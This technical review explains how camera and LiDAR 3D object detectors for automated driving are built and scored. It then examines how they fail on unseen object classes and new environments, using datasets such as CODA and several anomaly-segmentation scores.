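# Robustness of camera and LiDAR perception to unseen object classes and novel driving environments

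## How camera and LiDAR detectors are built and tested

An automated vehicle must detect what surrounds it before it can plan a path. It does this largely with neural networks that use camera images, LiDAR measurements or both to draw a box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist. LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser pulses. The networks are trained on recorded drives in which human annotators have already drawn the correct boxes. Any such dataset covers a few cities, a particular sensor set-up, some weather conditions and a short list of object classes. Robustness here means how accurate the boxes remain when the vehicle encounters something outside the dataset. This may be a kind of object nobody labelled, such as a sofa in the lane, or an ordinary car in fog, in another country or recorded by a different laser scanner.

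A detector is a network that outputs 3D boxes. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in their survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, define a 3D box by the three coordinates of its centre, its length, width and height, its heading angle, and a class such as "car". The detector adds a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, to each box.

### What the sensors record

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. It shows edges, texture and colour in detail but does not record distances.

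In each sweep, a LiDAR sensor sends out a fixed number of vertically stacked beams and repeats the measurement in a full circle. Each measurement gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse, the beam's two angles and the strength of the reflection. Trigonometry converts the distances and angles into 3D points, which together with their reflected intensities form a point cloud. The points thin out quickly with distance. In the nuScenes dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), an object 3 m away can collect up to 12,000 points, and an object 80 m away at most about 100.

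Most published results come from a few public datasets. KITTI (2012) set the pattern of recording drives with an instrumented car and annotating them, but it covers only daytime and good weather. In nuScenes, about 19% of the annotated moments are rainy and 12% are at night. The Waymo Open Dataset, presented in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), averages 177,000 LiDAR points per frame, compared with 34,000 in nuScenes. ONCE has many more raw recordings, but only about 15,000 of its more than one million LiDAR frames are annotated, according to *SPOT* (2023), a paper on pre-training LiDAR networks. *SemanticKITTI* (2019) reuses KITTI's drives and assigns a class to every LiDAR point.

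| Dataset | Place | Sensors | Labelled classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | 64-beam LiDAR, 4 cameras | 8, of which the usual benchmark tests 3 (car, pedestrian, cyclist); boxes only in the front camera's view |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 32-beam LiDAR, 6 cameras, 5 radars | 23, of which the detection task uses 10 |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 LiDARs, 5 cameras | 4 (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, sign) |
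| ONCE | China | 40-beam LiDAR, cameras | 5 |
| SemanticKITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | KITTI's LiDAR | 28, one for each point |

### From a LiDAR sweep to a box

Suppose a hatchback 4.2 m long, 1.7 m wide and 1.5 m high is stopped 20 m ahead. The laser reaches only the surfaces that face the sensor, so the data contain points on the car's rear and perhaps one side, and the detector has to infer the rest of the car.

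LiDAR points come in no particular order, but convolutional networks, the standard tool for images, need a regular grid. One solution is to divide space into small blocks called voxels. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) uses voxels 0.2 m wide, 0.2 m deep and 0.4 m high, more than 90% of which are typically empty. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) uses vertical columns, called pillars, that are 0.16 m on a side and not divided by height. Its detection area of 70.4 by 80 m holds 220,000 pillars, of which only 6,000 to 9,000 contain any points. The example car's footprint covers about 280 pillars. Choosing a cell size involves a compromise in every design, because smaller cells preserve more detail but halving the cell size quadruples the number of cells on the ground plane.

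PointPillars then describes each point by nine numbers: its position and intensity, its offset from the average of the points in its pillar, and its offset from the pillar's centre. A small network converts these into 64 features and keeps the largest value of each feature in the pillar. PointPillars then places each pillar's features back at its location on the ground to form a bird's-eye-view feature map, an overhead grid whose cells hold learned numbers. This view is useful because a car takes up the same area at 10 m as at 50 m, and objects hardly ever cover one another. Convolutional layers then combine neighbouring cells, so that a cell near the middle of the hatchback carries information about the whole vehicle.

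The last part of the network, the head, turns the map into boxes. Many heads start from anchors, which are template boxes of fixed size that the designers place all over the map. The car anchor in PointPillars is 1.6 m wide, 3.9 m long and 1.5 m high, in two orientations at right angles. For every anchor, the network outputs a probability that it matches a car and corrections to its position, size and angle. For the hatchback, the length correction should be log(4.2/3.9), or about 0.07. If the anchor is 0.2 m off centre, the position correction is that distance divided by the diagonal of the anchor's base, or about 0.05. Several neighbouring anchors will fit the same car, so a final step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it too much. Designers usually set the anchor close to the average object size in the training data, as Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point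 out in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*. The anchor therefore still reflects the typical car size in the training region when the vehicle drives elsewhere.

Anchor-free heads don't use templates. The best known is CenterPoint, introduced in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020). It produces one overhead heatmap per class and is trained to place a small, smooth bump at the centre of every labelled object. At test time, each local peak counts as an object, and the peak's value is the confidence score. The hatchback might appear as a peak of 0.9 in the car heatmap, 20 m ahead. Other outputs at the same cell give the object's size, height above ground and heading. An optional second stage then refines the box and its score.

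### From a camera image to a box

A nuScenes front camera has a 70° field of view and produces images 1600 pixels wide, so the rear of the same hatchback would cover roughly 97 by 86 pixels. 2D detection means finding that rectangle, and it can work the same way as the centre head. In CenterNet, the image detector that *Tracking Objects as Points* (2020) builds on, a peak in the heatmap marks the object's centre and gives the confidence, while a second output gives the width and height of the box in pixels.

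A single image does not determine how far away an object is, so the network can only estimate distance from learned cues. A car that is 10% larger and 10% farther away fills the same pixels, so a 10% error in the car's estimated size becomes a 2 m error in distance at 20 m.

Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, proposed a way to keep that uncertainty in view. For each position in a reduced version of the image, their network predicts a feature vector **c** that describes what is there, and a probability α_d for each distance *d* from 4 to 45 m in steps of 1 m. It then places a copy of the features at every distance along the line of sight, scaled by the probability:

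**c**_d = α_d **c**

If the network gives the hatchback a probability of 0.7 at 20 m, 0.2 at 21 m and 0.1 at 19 m, most of its features land in about the right place. If the network assigns equal probability to every depth, the features spread evenly along the ray. The network then places the copies from all cameras in an overhead grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, and adds up those that fall in the same cell. Philion and Fidler used the resulting map to mark vehicles and road surface. Later work added detection heads, so that the camera path also ends in a 3D box with a class and a confidence. The depth is still a learned estimate, not a measurement, which is a reason for caution when scenes differ from the training images.

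### Scoring the boxes

A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume the two boxes share divided by the total they cover. Suppose the detector gets the hatchback's size, height and heading right but places the box 0.4 m too far forward. Seen from above, the boxes share 3.8 × 1.7 = 6.46 m² and together cover 7.82 m², so the IoU is 0.83. If the box is also 0.3 m too far to one side, the IoU falls to 0.59. Waymo Open requires 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians, so the second box counts as a false alarm and the hatchback as missed.

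The nuScenes benchmark uses the distance between box centres instead, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, because a small error can leave the predicted and true boxes for a thin object, such as a pedestrian, with no overlap. The second box, whose centre is off by exactly 0.5 m, meets three of the four limits. Scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Imagine four real cars and a detector that returns five boxes:

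| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall the share of real cars found. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where each recall level takes the best precision available at that level or beyond:

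AP = ∫₀¹ max_{r′ ≥ r} p(r′) dr

Here precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then 0 because the detector never finds the fourth car. AP is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69, which papers often write as 69. The benchmarks differ in how they sample the curve, and they average AP over classes to get mean AP.

Average recall (AR) is the fraction of real objects that a detector finds, averaged over IoU thresholds. If the same detector finds three of the four cars under a loose threshold, two under a stricter one and one under the strictest, its AR is (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.5. False alarms do not lower AR unless the benchmark caps the number of boxes.

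These measures don't fully reflect safety. Mao and colleagues note that AP can penalise missing an object just in front of the vehicle about as much as missing one far away.

### Joining the two sensors

Camera and LiDAR have complementary strengths but are hard to fuse because they capture the scene from different viewpoints. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes the problems with converting one sensor's data into the other's format. When LiDAR points are projected onto the image, neighbouring pixels can represent points many metres apart. When image features are attached to LiDAR points, fewer than 5% of the features match a point from a 32-beam scanner. BEVFusion instead converts both sensors' data into bird's-eye-view maps, stacks the maps and uses convolutional layers to correct small misalignments between them. It reached a mean AP of 68.5 on the nuScenes validation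 set, while the best LiDAR-only and camera-only detectors in the comparison reached 59.6 and 41.7 respectively. These figures are from 2022, and the models differ in more than their sensors, so the gaps are only a rough guide to what each sensor contributes.

*STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo model with up to 500 million parameters that keeps the same basic layout. It sorts LiDAR points into voxels, uses predicted depth to lift camera features into 3D, combines the two sets of features in a bird's-eye view and finishes with a centre-style head. It scores 81.8 on the Waymo Open test set, using a version of AP that also penalises heading errors, compared with the previous best of 80.2. On this benchmark, cameras add little to a strong LiDAR detector, at least for familiar classes. Adding them to a smaller, LiDAR-only version of the model raised the validation score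 only from 74.9 to 75.7, perhaps partly because Waymo's LiDAR data are much denser than those of nuScenes.

### Training on a closed list

All the detectors described so far are closed-set detectors, which can only report objects as one of the classes they were trained on. This limit comes from the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. In VoxelNet, an anchor that overlaps a labelled car with an IoU above 0.6 has a target score of 1. An anchor whose IoU with every labelled box is below 0.45 has a target of 0, and training ignores those in between. This rule treats an object that the annotators had no class for in the same way as empty asphalt. Annotators for Waymo Open drew LiDAR boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. If a sofa lay in the road, every anchor over it would have a target of 0, and training would lower the detector's scores for sofas. Centre heads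 treat unlabelled objects the same way, since their target heatmap is close to zero except around labelled centres.

If an object never appeared in the training drives, the network has not been trained either to ignore it or to detect it, so it may miss the object or give it a box with the wrong class. Defining "unseen" precisely is harder than these examples suggest.

The standard metric, AP, also covers only the listed classes, so missing the sofa does not lower a detector's score. If the detector labels the sofa as a car, the box counts as a false alarm. More data of the same sort does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained on 50 million examples, most of them with boxes from an automatic labeller trained on human annotations. Such a labeller can add examples of existing categories but not categories that nobody labelled.

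Segmentation networks fail differently from detectors because they assign a class to every pixel or LiDAR point, including those on road, buildings and vegetation, whereas detectors output boxes and leave the space between them unlabeled. A closed-set segmentation network must therefore assign the sofa's points to one of its known classes, and whether that class is "road" or "car" greatly affects what the vehicle does next.

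### Two kinds of change

Semantic shift is a change in the kinds of object that appear, such as a horse-drawn cart in front of a detector with classes only for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Covariate shift is a change in how objects of known classes appear in the sensor data. In thick fog, for example, a car's outline fades in the camera image, and its point cloud loses points or gains spurious ones. Eskandar and colleagues group the main causes of covariate shift in LiDAR data into location, sensor and weather.

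The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Under covariate shift, the detector must keep choosing the correct class from its list despite the changed conditions, but under semantic shift the correct class is not on the list. The two occur together on real roads. When Caesar and colleagues released nuScenes, they named different countries, lighting and rain, along with previously unseen object types, as open problems for detection. Researchers call inputs of either kind out-of-distribution (OOD) because they do not come from the distribution that produced the training data, and some methods compute an OOD score to flag them. Attacks in which someone designs a pattern or signal to fool the detector are a different problem.

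## What counts as an object the detector has not seen

For an image classifier, "not seen in training" has a clear meaning. A network that reads handwritten digits has ten classes, and a photograph of a cat belongs to none of them, so the photograph is out-of-distribution. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* that this definition does not work for detectors. A detector learns the foreground classes it should report and a background class that holds everything else. A sofa counts as background, which the network did train on. Foreground and background together include every possible object, so no object would be out-of-distribution.

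### Eight kinds of object

Huang and colleagues avoid the puzzle by separating what belongs to a class from what the training data contains. The true foreground includes every cyclist in the world, while the training foreground includes only the cyclists in the training data. They divide the background in the same way, then split each group by whether the detector drew a box, which gives eight types. Huang and colleagues supplied the examples for types 3 to 7.

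| Type | Belongs to | Represented in training? | Detected? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreground | Yes | Yes | An ordinary car with a box |
| 2 | Foreground | Yes | No | An ordinary car without one |
| 3 | Foreground | No | Yes | A cyclist with a dog on his back |
| 4 | Foreground | No | No | A person in a costume |
| 5 | Background | Yes | Yes | A common traffic cone, reported as a pedestrian |
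| 6 | Background | Yes | No | A common bush |
| 7 | Background | No | Yes | An uncommon bike rack, reported as a pedestrian |
| 8 | Background | No | No | A sofa in the lane |

A PointPillars detector classified a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86, and a signboard as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. Either error could make a vehicle brake hard when no pedestrian is there.

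Huang and colleagues measure unfamiliarity against the foreground training data alone, so types 3 to 8 all count as out-of-distribution (OOD), even the common bush. Their experiments cover types 3, 5 and 7, which have a box that can be given an OOD score. They leave out types 6 and 8 on the grounds that undetected background does not affect the detector's performance or the systems that use its output. That is reasonable for a bush beside the road but not for a sofa in the lane, which the scheme treats as background only because no annotator had a class for it. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024) instead treats strollers and debris as foreground that the detector should report but has no class for.

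The scheme is also hard to apply to background objects, because nobody labelled them. To decide whether a bike rack is type 5 or type 7, someone would have to search the training recordings for bike racks.

### What "object" means

Camera researchers had a related problem with open-set models, which recognise their known classes and mark other objects as "unknown". Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, argue that finding every unknown object is an ill-posed task because "object" has no definition. For example, a box around a car's tyre is a false alarm unless tyres count as objects. The labels in common test sets do not settle such cases. COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, has boxes for only 80 classes. COCO-Open, a relabelled version released with *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), has more than four times as many boxes for unknown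 objects as the original. A model that found those extra objects would get no credit for them under the original labels.

Hosoya and colleagues propose counting an unknown object only if it belongs to a known super-class, such as a new traffic sign for a detector that already knows some signs. *Open-set object detection* (Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several super-classes. Its benchmark of road photographs, OpenImagesRoad, has 50 known and 113 unknown classes, and any detection outside the listed super-classes counts as an error. This makes scoring possible, but the benchmark cannot test for a sofa in the road, because Ammar and colleagues dropped every image containing furniture in order to exclude indoor scenes.

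### Absent, unlabelled, rare and unusual

An unseen class is a kind of object for which the detector had no labelled examples, though such objects may still have been in the training recordings. Ammar and colleagues reserve "unseen" for objects that were completely absent from the recordings. The distinction matters because training lowers the detector's scores for objects that are present but unlabelled, but not for absent ones.

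Whether the training images contain unlabelled examples of the unknown classes can also change how methods compare. Ammar and colleagues tested OpenDet, which flags detections whose internal features lie far from those of the known classes, and their own OW-DETR++, which learns an "unknown" class from unlabelled training regions that look like objects. On a benchmark whose training images contain many of the test classes without labels, OW-DETR++ found 56% of the unknown objects and OpenDet 33%, in images without any known object. On OpenImagesRoad, where the training images contain none of the unknown classes, the figures were 85% and 82%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways as well, but the narrower gap is consistent with OW-DETR++ owing part of its lead on the first benchmark to unlabelled examples of the test classes in the training images.

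A rare class has labels, but very few. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common, compared with 36 times in KITTI. Caesar and colleagues deliberately chose scenes with ambulances and animals, so the imbalance on ordinary roads is probably worse. More examples can help with a rare class because the detector already has that class as a possible output. But a detector trained for the nuScenes detection task has no class for animals, even though the annotators labeled them.

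An object can also belong to a well-covered class but look unlike its other members. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a collection of unusual objects from existing driving datasets, distinguishes new classes, such as dogs, from new instances of common classes. A standard detector cannot classify a dog correctly, whereas it should classify an oddly shaped truck as a truck but often does not.

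### Three hard cases

An overturned bus is an unusual form of a known class for a nuScenes detector, because nuScenes has a bus class. The bus's roof and underside face sideways, and its height and width are swapped. In the scheme of Huang and colleagues, it is type 3 if the detector finds it and type 4 if not. For a KITTI detector with the usual three classes, even an upright bus is unlisted. Waymo's "vehicle" class includes diggers, so a digger is a known object in Waymo but an unlisted one in KITTI.

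The only fully correct label for a person in a costume is "pedestrian". A vehicle that receives "unknown" instead may still stop in time, but it loses the information that the object can walk. Benchmarks count "unknown" as an error here. Kösel and colleagues describe a milder case, in which their method flagged a mail delivery truck as unfamiliar. This was an error according to the labels because trucks were a known class, but they considered the answer sound because the vehicle looked so different from other trucks.

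Whether a traffic cone counts as unseen depends on the dataset. It is one of the ten nuScenes detection classes, with 15,597 annotations in the validation set. Huang and colleagues use it as their example of familiar background in KITTI. In CODA, cones count as a new class, and together with barriers and other traffic facilities they make up most of the collection. Calling an object "unseen" therefore requires naming the training set and saying whether the object was in the recordings, whether it was labeled and in what form it appeared.

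### Building a test

Measuring how a detector handles unseen objects requires data that contcontains such objects. In *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 datasets and how their makers obtained the unusual objects.

| Method | Example | Strength | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging objects on a road | Lost and Found: 42 kinds of object near Stuttgart | Real objects and real sensor data | Slow, small, and unsafe for dangerous situations |
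| Collecting web images | RoadAnomaly21: 100 test images | Objects that are hard to stage, such as an elephant | Mixed cameras and viewpoints, no LiDAR |
| Pasting objects into recordings | Fishyscapes Static: 1,000 test images | Cheap, with exact labels | The insertion itself can give the object away |
| Simulating whole scenes | StreetHazards: 250 different objects | Full control over what training contains | Gap to reality, with odd sizes and places |
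| Withholding a class | Vistas-NP: over 11,000 images, people withheld | Large and real | The "unusual" objects are ordinary |
| Mining existing recordings | CODA: 1,500 scenes | Real traffic and real sensors | The same kinds of object may be in training |

Most of the camera datasets define an unusual object as anything outside the 19 evaluation classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of German street images. A model trained on those classes may still have seen such objects, unlabeled, in its training images. *AnoVox* (2024) reviews earlier benchmarks and finds that the definition varies between datasets.

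Staging gives the most trustworthy sensor data but takes a lot of work. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) needed four people to record objects with LiDAR and cameras on a quiet road: a driver, someone to place the objects, and a spotter at each end to warn of traffic. Long recordings of a few staged scenes also add little variety. One dataset in the survey has 1,129 labelled frames from only 20 video sequences.

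Pasting is much cheaper, and Huang and colleagues used it for their LiDAR test. They took the points of single objects from a simulator, KITTI and Waymo, adjusted the intensities and added the points to KITTI scenes. They kept each object at its original distance from the sensor so that its point density would be right. Kösel and colleagues object that the result differs from a real measurement in two ways. A real object blocks the laser, so there are no points directly behind it, but the road and walls behind a pasted object remain fully visible. The pasted object's intensities also differ from those of the surrounding points. A model could detect pasted objects from these differences without recognising anything unfamiliar about the objects themselves.

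Huang and colleagues answer the point about shadows by noting that detector training often pastes extra cars and pedestrians into scenes, so the network has already seen objects without shadows. But their test pastes in only the unfamiliar objects, so an OOD score could still do better by picking up signs of pasting. They leave realistic intensities and placement to future work. As a useful control, Fishyscapes also pastes objects of known classes into its camera images, and a method that flags those objects is detecting the pasting.

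In the LiDAR test, Huang and colleagues kept a pasted object only if the detector gave it a box with a confidence above 0.3. The test can therefore show whether a method recognises wrong boxes, but not how often the detector misses an unfamiliar object altogether.

To avoid pasting, Kösel and colleagues withheld nine rare nuScenes classes, including strollers, debris, animals and police vehicles. They removed every training scene that contained one of these objects, because deleting only the labels would have trained the detector to treat the objects as background. Hosoya and colleagues acknowledge this risk in one of their own tests. Removing the scenes cut the training data by about 35%, but mean AP on the known classes fell only from 55.6 to 54.1. The test is realistic, but debris and objects that people push or pull account for 88% of its 4,513 unseen-object annotations, and it has no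 wheelchairs. It also cannot include objects that nuScenes does not label.

Mining starts from recordings of normal traffic. For the largest part of CODA, Li and colleagues grouped LiDAR points into clusters, projected these onto the camera images, and discarded clusters that a segmentation network marked as background or a detector recognised as common objects. Human annotators checked the rest, leaving 1,057 scenes out of a million. The definition of "unusual" therefore depends partly on what one detector failed to recognise. The procedure also removes ground-level points and very small clusters, so it is likely to miss flat debris.

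Nekrasov and colleagues raise a more basic objection about leakage, because cones and barriers in CODA may also occur in a model's training data. They accept this for open-set segmentation, where a model may learn from unlabelled objects, but not for a test of how it responds to something new. For their own recordings, they checked the miscellaneous objects in SemanticKITTI and the debris and pushable objects in nuScenes, and chose only objects that did not overlap with these. They also exclude parking meters, utility boxes and lamps from scoring, because the model had seen such objects unlabelled in training. This is stricter than comparing class lists, though it can't rule out objects that appeared in the training recordings but that the annotators missed.

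### Defining novelty by the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, turn this dependence on training data into a definition. "Corner case" is the usual term for a rare and difficult driving situation. Let *x* be a sensor recording, *y* its correct label, and P the distribution of the training data. A new recording is a corner case if

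P(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0

The two kinds of corner case correspond to semantic and covariate shift. In a semantic corner case, the label and the affected part of the recording both have near-zero probability, but the recording as a whole looks normal. In a covariate corner case, the label is familiar but the whole recording is improbable.

The definition corrects lists based on human intuition. An earlier taxonomy classed traffic jams as anomalies, although some automated driving systems on the market operate only in traffic jams. The definition also explains why a cone can be new to one detector and familiar to another, since a case stops being a corner case once similar examples are in the training data.

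However, the hard cases show gaps in these definitions. For a KITTI detector, a cone satisfies the general formula because no training example pairs its appearance with the label "cone", but it fits neither of the two kinds because cones do appear in the recordings. Schmidt and colleagues describe new variants of known categories, such as the overturned bus, as semantic, but their formula for semantic cases excludes the bus because "bus" is a familiar label.

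Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for camera images, so Schmidt and colleagues estimate them from a network's internal features. They report FPR95, the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. It was 84% for light artificial fog and 7% for thick fog. Segmentation accuracy, measured as mean IoU, was 75.8 in light fog and 68.5 in thick fog, so the fog that was harder to detect also reduced accuracy less. This is encouraging, but it rests on only three fog levels. For unfamiliar objects, their evidence is example images and a camera test on Lost and Found. Rare objects need not be dangerous, since some of the unusual objects in RoadAnomaly21 are in the sky.

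### Sorting objects by harm

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, drop object classes and train a detector to label everything "harmful" or "harmless". The label depends on a danger zone in front of the vehicle, about as wide as a lane and turned in the direction of steering. Its length is

depth = 2 × speed + minimum safe distance

with speed in metres per second. At 5 m/s the zone reaches 10 m plus the minimum distance. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside. The detector, a modified BEVFusion, receives a front camera image, LiDAR points, speed and steering angle, but not the zone itself.

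The detector was trained in the CARLA driving simulator and tested with 11 new kinds of object, including a barrel, a hay bale and a mailbox. Mean AP for harmful objects was 0.79 on familiar scenes. For new harmful objects, it was 0.71 when boxes that matched no labelled object were ignored and 0.65 when they counted as false alarms. For new harmless objects, counting those boxes as false alarms lowered mean AP from 0.73 to 0.35. The detector therefore placed many boxes on unlabelled things, mostly outside the danger zone.

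Under this approach, a sofa in the lane has a correct label, "harmful", even if no annotator ever thought of sofas. But the label does not distinguish between kinds of object, so an empty cardboard box and a concrete block in the same place get the same label, and a child at the kerb is labelled harmless until the zone reaches the child. The label also changes with speed. In one example from Taha and colleagues, an object is harmful at 6.6 m/s but harmless at 1.4 m/s, even though it is closer by then. They call the rule a simplified first step and accept that real harm also depends on what the object is.

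Once there is a box, the speed and steering angle determine the label by simple geometry, so this step hardly needs a network. Finding an object of unfamiliar shape is still difficult, and the evidence for this comes from 11 simulated objects and a detector trained on many other static props in the same simulator.

Some dataset makers require an object to be both dangerous and novel. Li and colleagues include an object if it could block the vehicle's path and is either a new class or an unusual instance of a common one. Nekrasov and colleagues include objects that may endanger the vehicle and were absent from training. Both definitions cover a sofa in the lane but not a bush beside the road. They also exclude the bike rack because it stands at the roadside, although a detector that reports it as a pedestrian can still make the vehicle brake.

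## How camera models respond to unseen objects

A closed-set camera model tends to make one of two errors with an object outside its training classes. It may treat the object as background, so the vehicle gets no warning, or it may assign the object a known class, often with high confidence.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SDAC*, produced both errors in the CARLA simulator. They trained a segmentation network without a bus class, and it labelled an overturned white bus on the road ahead as buildings. They also tested ORE and OpenDet, two detectors designed to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown", after training them on cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles. In 377 images with one truck or bus each, ORE assigned a known class to 284 of the vehicles and OpenDet to 252. In 375 images with one to three small obstacles each, such as boxes and cones, the counts were 79 and 51. Much of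 the difference is probably because trucks look more like cars than boxes do, though the obstacles were also far smaller.

Camera detectors can miss objects of a known class when they appear in an unusual pose. Gong and colleagues trained standard detectors only on standing people, then tested them on simulated accident scenes with a person lying on the road. Faster R-CNN reached an average precision (AP) of 0.2 out of 100 for these people. Training with rotated and flipped images raised its AP to 21.7, but two other detectors reached at most about 7.

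### How training produces the errors

Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then assigns each region either a class or "background". If a training image contains an unlabelled sofa, training treats it as background in both steps, as it does in the LiDAR detectors. Even if the training images contain no sofas, training repeatedly teaches the detector to suppress whatever does not look like a listed class.

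The second error comes largely from the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. For every pixel, a segmentation network computes one number per class, called a logit. With logits z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class *k* is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training minimises −log p_y, where *y* is the correct class. This loss falls when the correct logit rises relative to the others. The loss excludes pixels that belong to none of the listed classes, so the network is not trained to reject all of them.

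The probabilities must add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between logits. If four classes have logits of 12, 7, 7 and 7, the first class gets a probability of 0.98. Logits of 2, −3, −3 and −3 give the same probability, although each is ten lower. The model therefore assigns "car" a high probability even on weak evidence, as long as the evidence for every other class is much weaker.

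### CODA: real scenes, few objects found

CODA, a collection of unusual objects from existing driving datasets, showed how often detectors fail on real roads. Li and colleagues assembled 1,500 scenes from Germany, Singapore and China, with 5,937 annotated objects in 34 classes. More than 90% of the objects fall outside the common classes. About 9% of the scenes are at night and 4% are in rain.

The LiDAR clustering used to find the 1,057 scenes from ONCE draws a line between two neighbouring laser points and measures the angle between that line and the longer beam. A large angle suggests that the points lie side by side on one surface, while a small angle suggests that one lies well behind the other, so the algorithm puts them in separate clusters. The other 443 scenes came from KITTI and nuScenes and needed no automatic search, because annotators could choose from existing labels for uncommon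 objects. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, suggested class names. One annotator corrected each label and box, and two others checked the result.

Li and colleagues then tested detectors trained on the large driving datasets SODA10M, BDD100K and Waymo. They measured average recall because CODA labels only the difficult objects, and a correct box around an unlabelled ordinary car would have lowered average precision. The table gives some of the results in percent.

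| Detector | Training data | AR on that dataset's own test images | AR on all CODA objects | AR on common classes | AR on novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 28.7 | not possible |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 | 7.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | SODA10M | 46.9 | 6.8 | 23.9 | not possible |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

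No standard detector exceeded 12.8% average recall on CODA. The figures for all CODA objects ignore the predicted class, so a dog with a well-placed box labelled "pedestrian" counts as found. The low recall therefore reflects missing or badly placed boxes rather than mislabelling. Even at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the best detector found only about a quarter of the objects.

Two details of the test affect how to interpret the 12.8%. The ONCE scenes are harder by construction because they contain objects that one detector had already missed, and the same RetinaNet scored 10.2% on that part. RetinaNet also produced many more boxes than the other detectors. When trained on SODA10M, it averaged 86 boxes per image, compared with 21 for Cascade R-CNN. When Li and colleagues counted only the ten most confident boxes, both scored about 5.5%.

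ORE, the one open-world detector in the test, builds on Faster R-CNN and uses an energy score to separate known from unknown objects. Li and colleagues fitted this score on extra labelled images. ORE found more CODA objects than Faster R-CNN overall, but fewer from the common classes, and it marked only 3.4% of the novel objects as unknown. It did even worse in simulation tests by Gong and colleagues, where its AP for unknown objects never exceeded 0.04. They suspect that ORE fitted its energy score to low-confidence boxes of a kind that it discards at test time. OpenDet did much better on trucks and buses, with an AP of 55.5, but its AP on small obstacles was only 5.3.

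On the KITTI part of CODA, Li and colleagues also tested two anomaly-detection methods. One reconstructs each input from a memory of normal examples, and the other generates a new image from the predicted segmentation and compares it with the original. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the first method detected 22% of large objects and 2% of medium ones, the second detected 18% and 9%, and Faster R-CNN detected 8% and 7%. The mining procedure itself, used as a detector, found 45% of large objects and 24% of medium ones. Because it was not used to select the KITTI scenes, its higher detection rates suggest that LiDAR's shape measurements helped more than the image-based anomaly scores did.

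With one labelled example per class, the better of two methods for learning from few examples reached an average recall of only 6.7%. All these scores come from detectors from 2022 or earlier, so CODA's 12.8% may not reflect how newer detectors perform.

### Four scores for one pixel

Anomaly segmentation replaces the forced choice of class with an OOD score for every pixel and flags those above a threshold. The simplest scores use the outputs of an ordinary segmentation network and need no retraining. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, a survey of the field, describe how researchers adapted several of them from whole-image classification. Written so that a higher value means a less familiar pixel, the four most common are:

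- Maximum softmax: 1 − max_k p_k
- Maximum logit: −max_k z_k
- Entropy: −Σ_k p_k log p_k
- Energy: −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Entropy is highest when the probabilities are spread evenly. The full energy formula includes a temperature, set to 1 here, that scales the logits.

A network with only four classes might give a pixel on the sofa logits of 1 for road, 0 for building, 4 for car and 1 for truck. The exponentials are 2.7, 1, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to 61.0, so "car" gets a probability of 54.6/61.0 = 0.89. The maximum-softmax anomaly score is therefore 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, and the energy is −log 61.0 = −4.11. By comparison, a pixel on an ordinary delivery truck might get logits of 1, 0, 9 and 10, where the car logit is high because the truck looks somewhat like a car.

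| Score | Sofa pixel | Truck pixel | Which looks less familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.11 | 0.27 | Truck |
| Entropy | 0.44 | 0.58 | Truck |
| Maximum logit | −4.00 | −10.00 | Sofa |
| Energy | −4.11 | −10.31 | Sofa |

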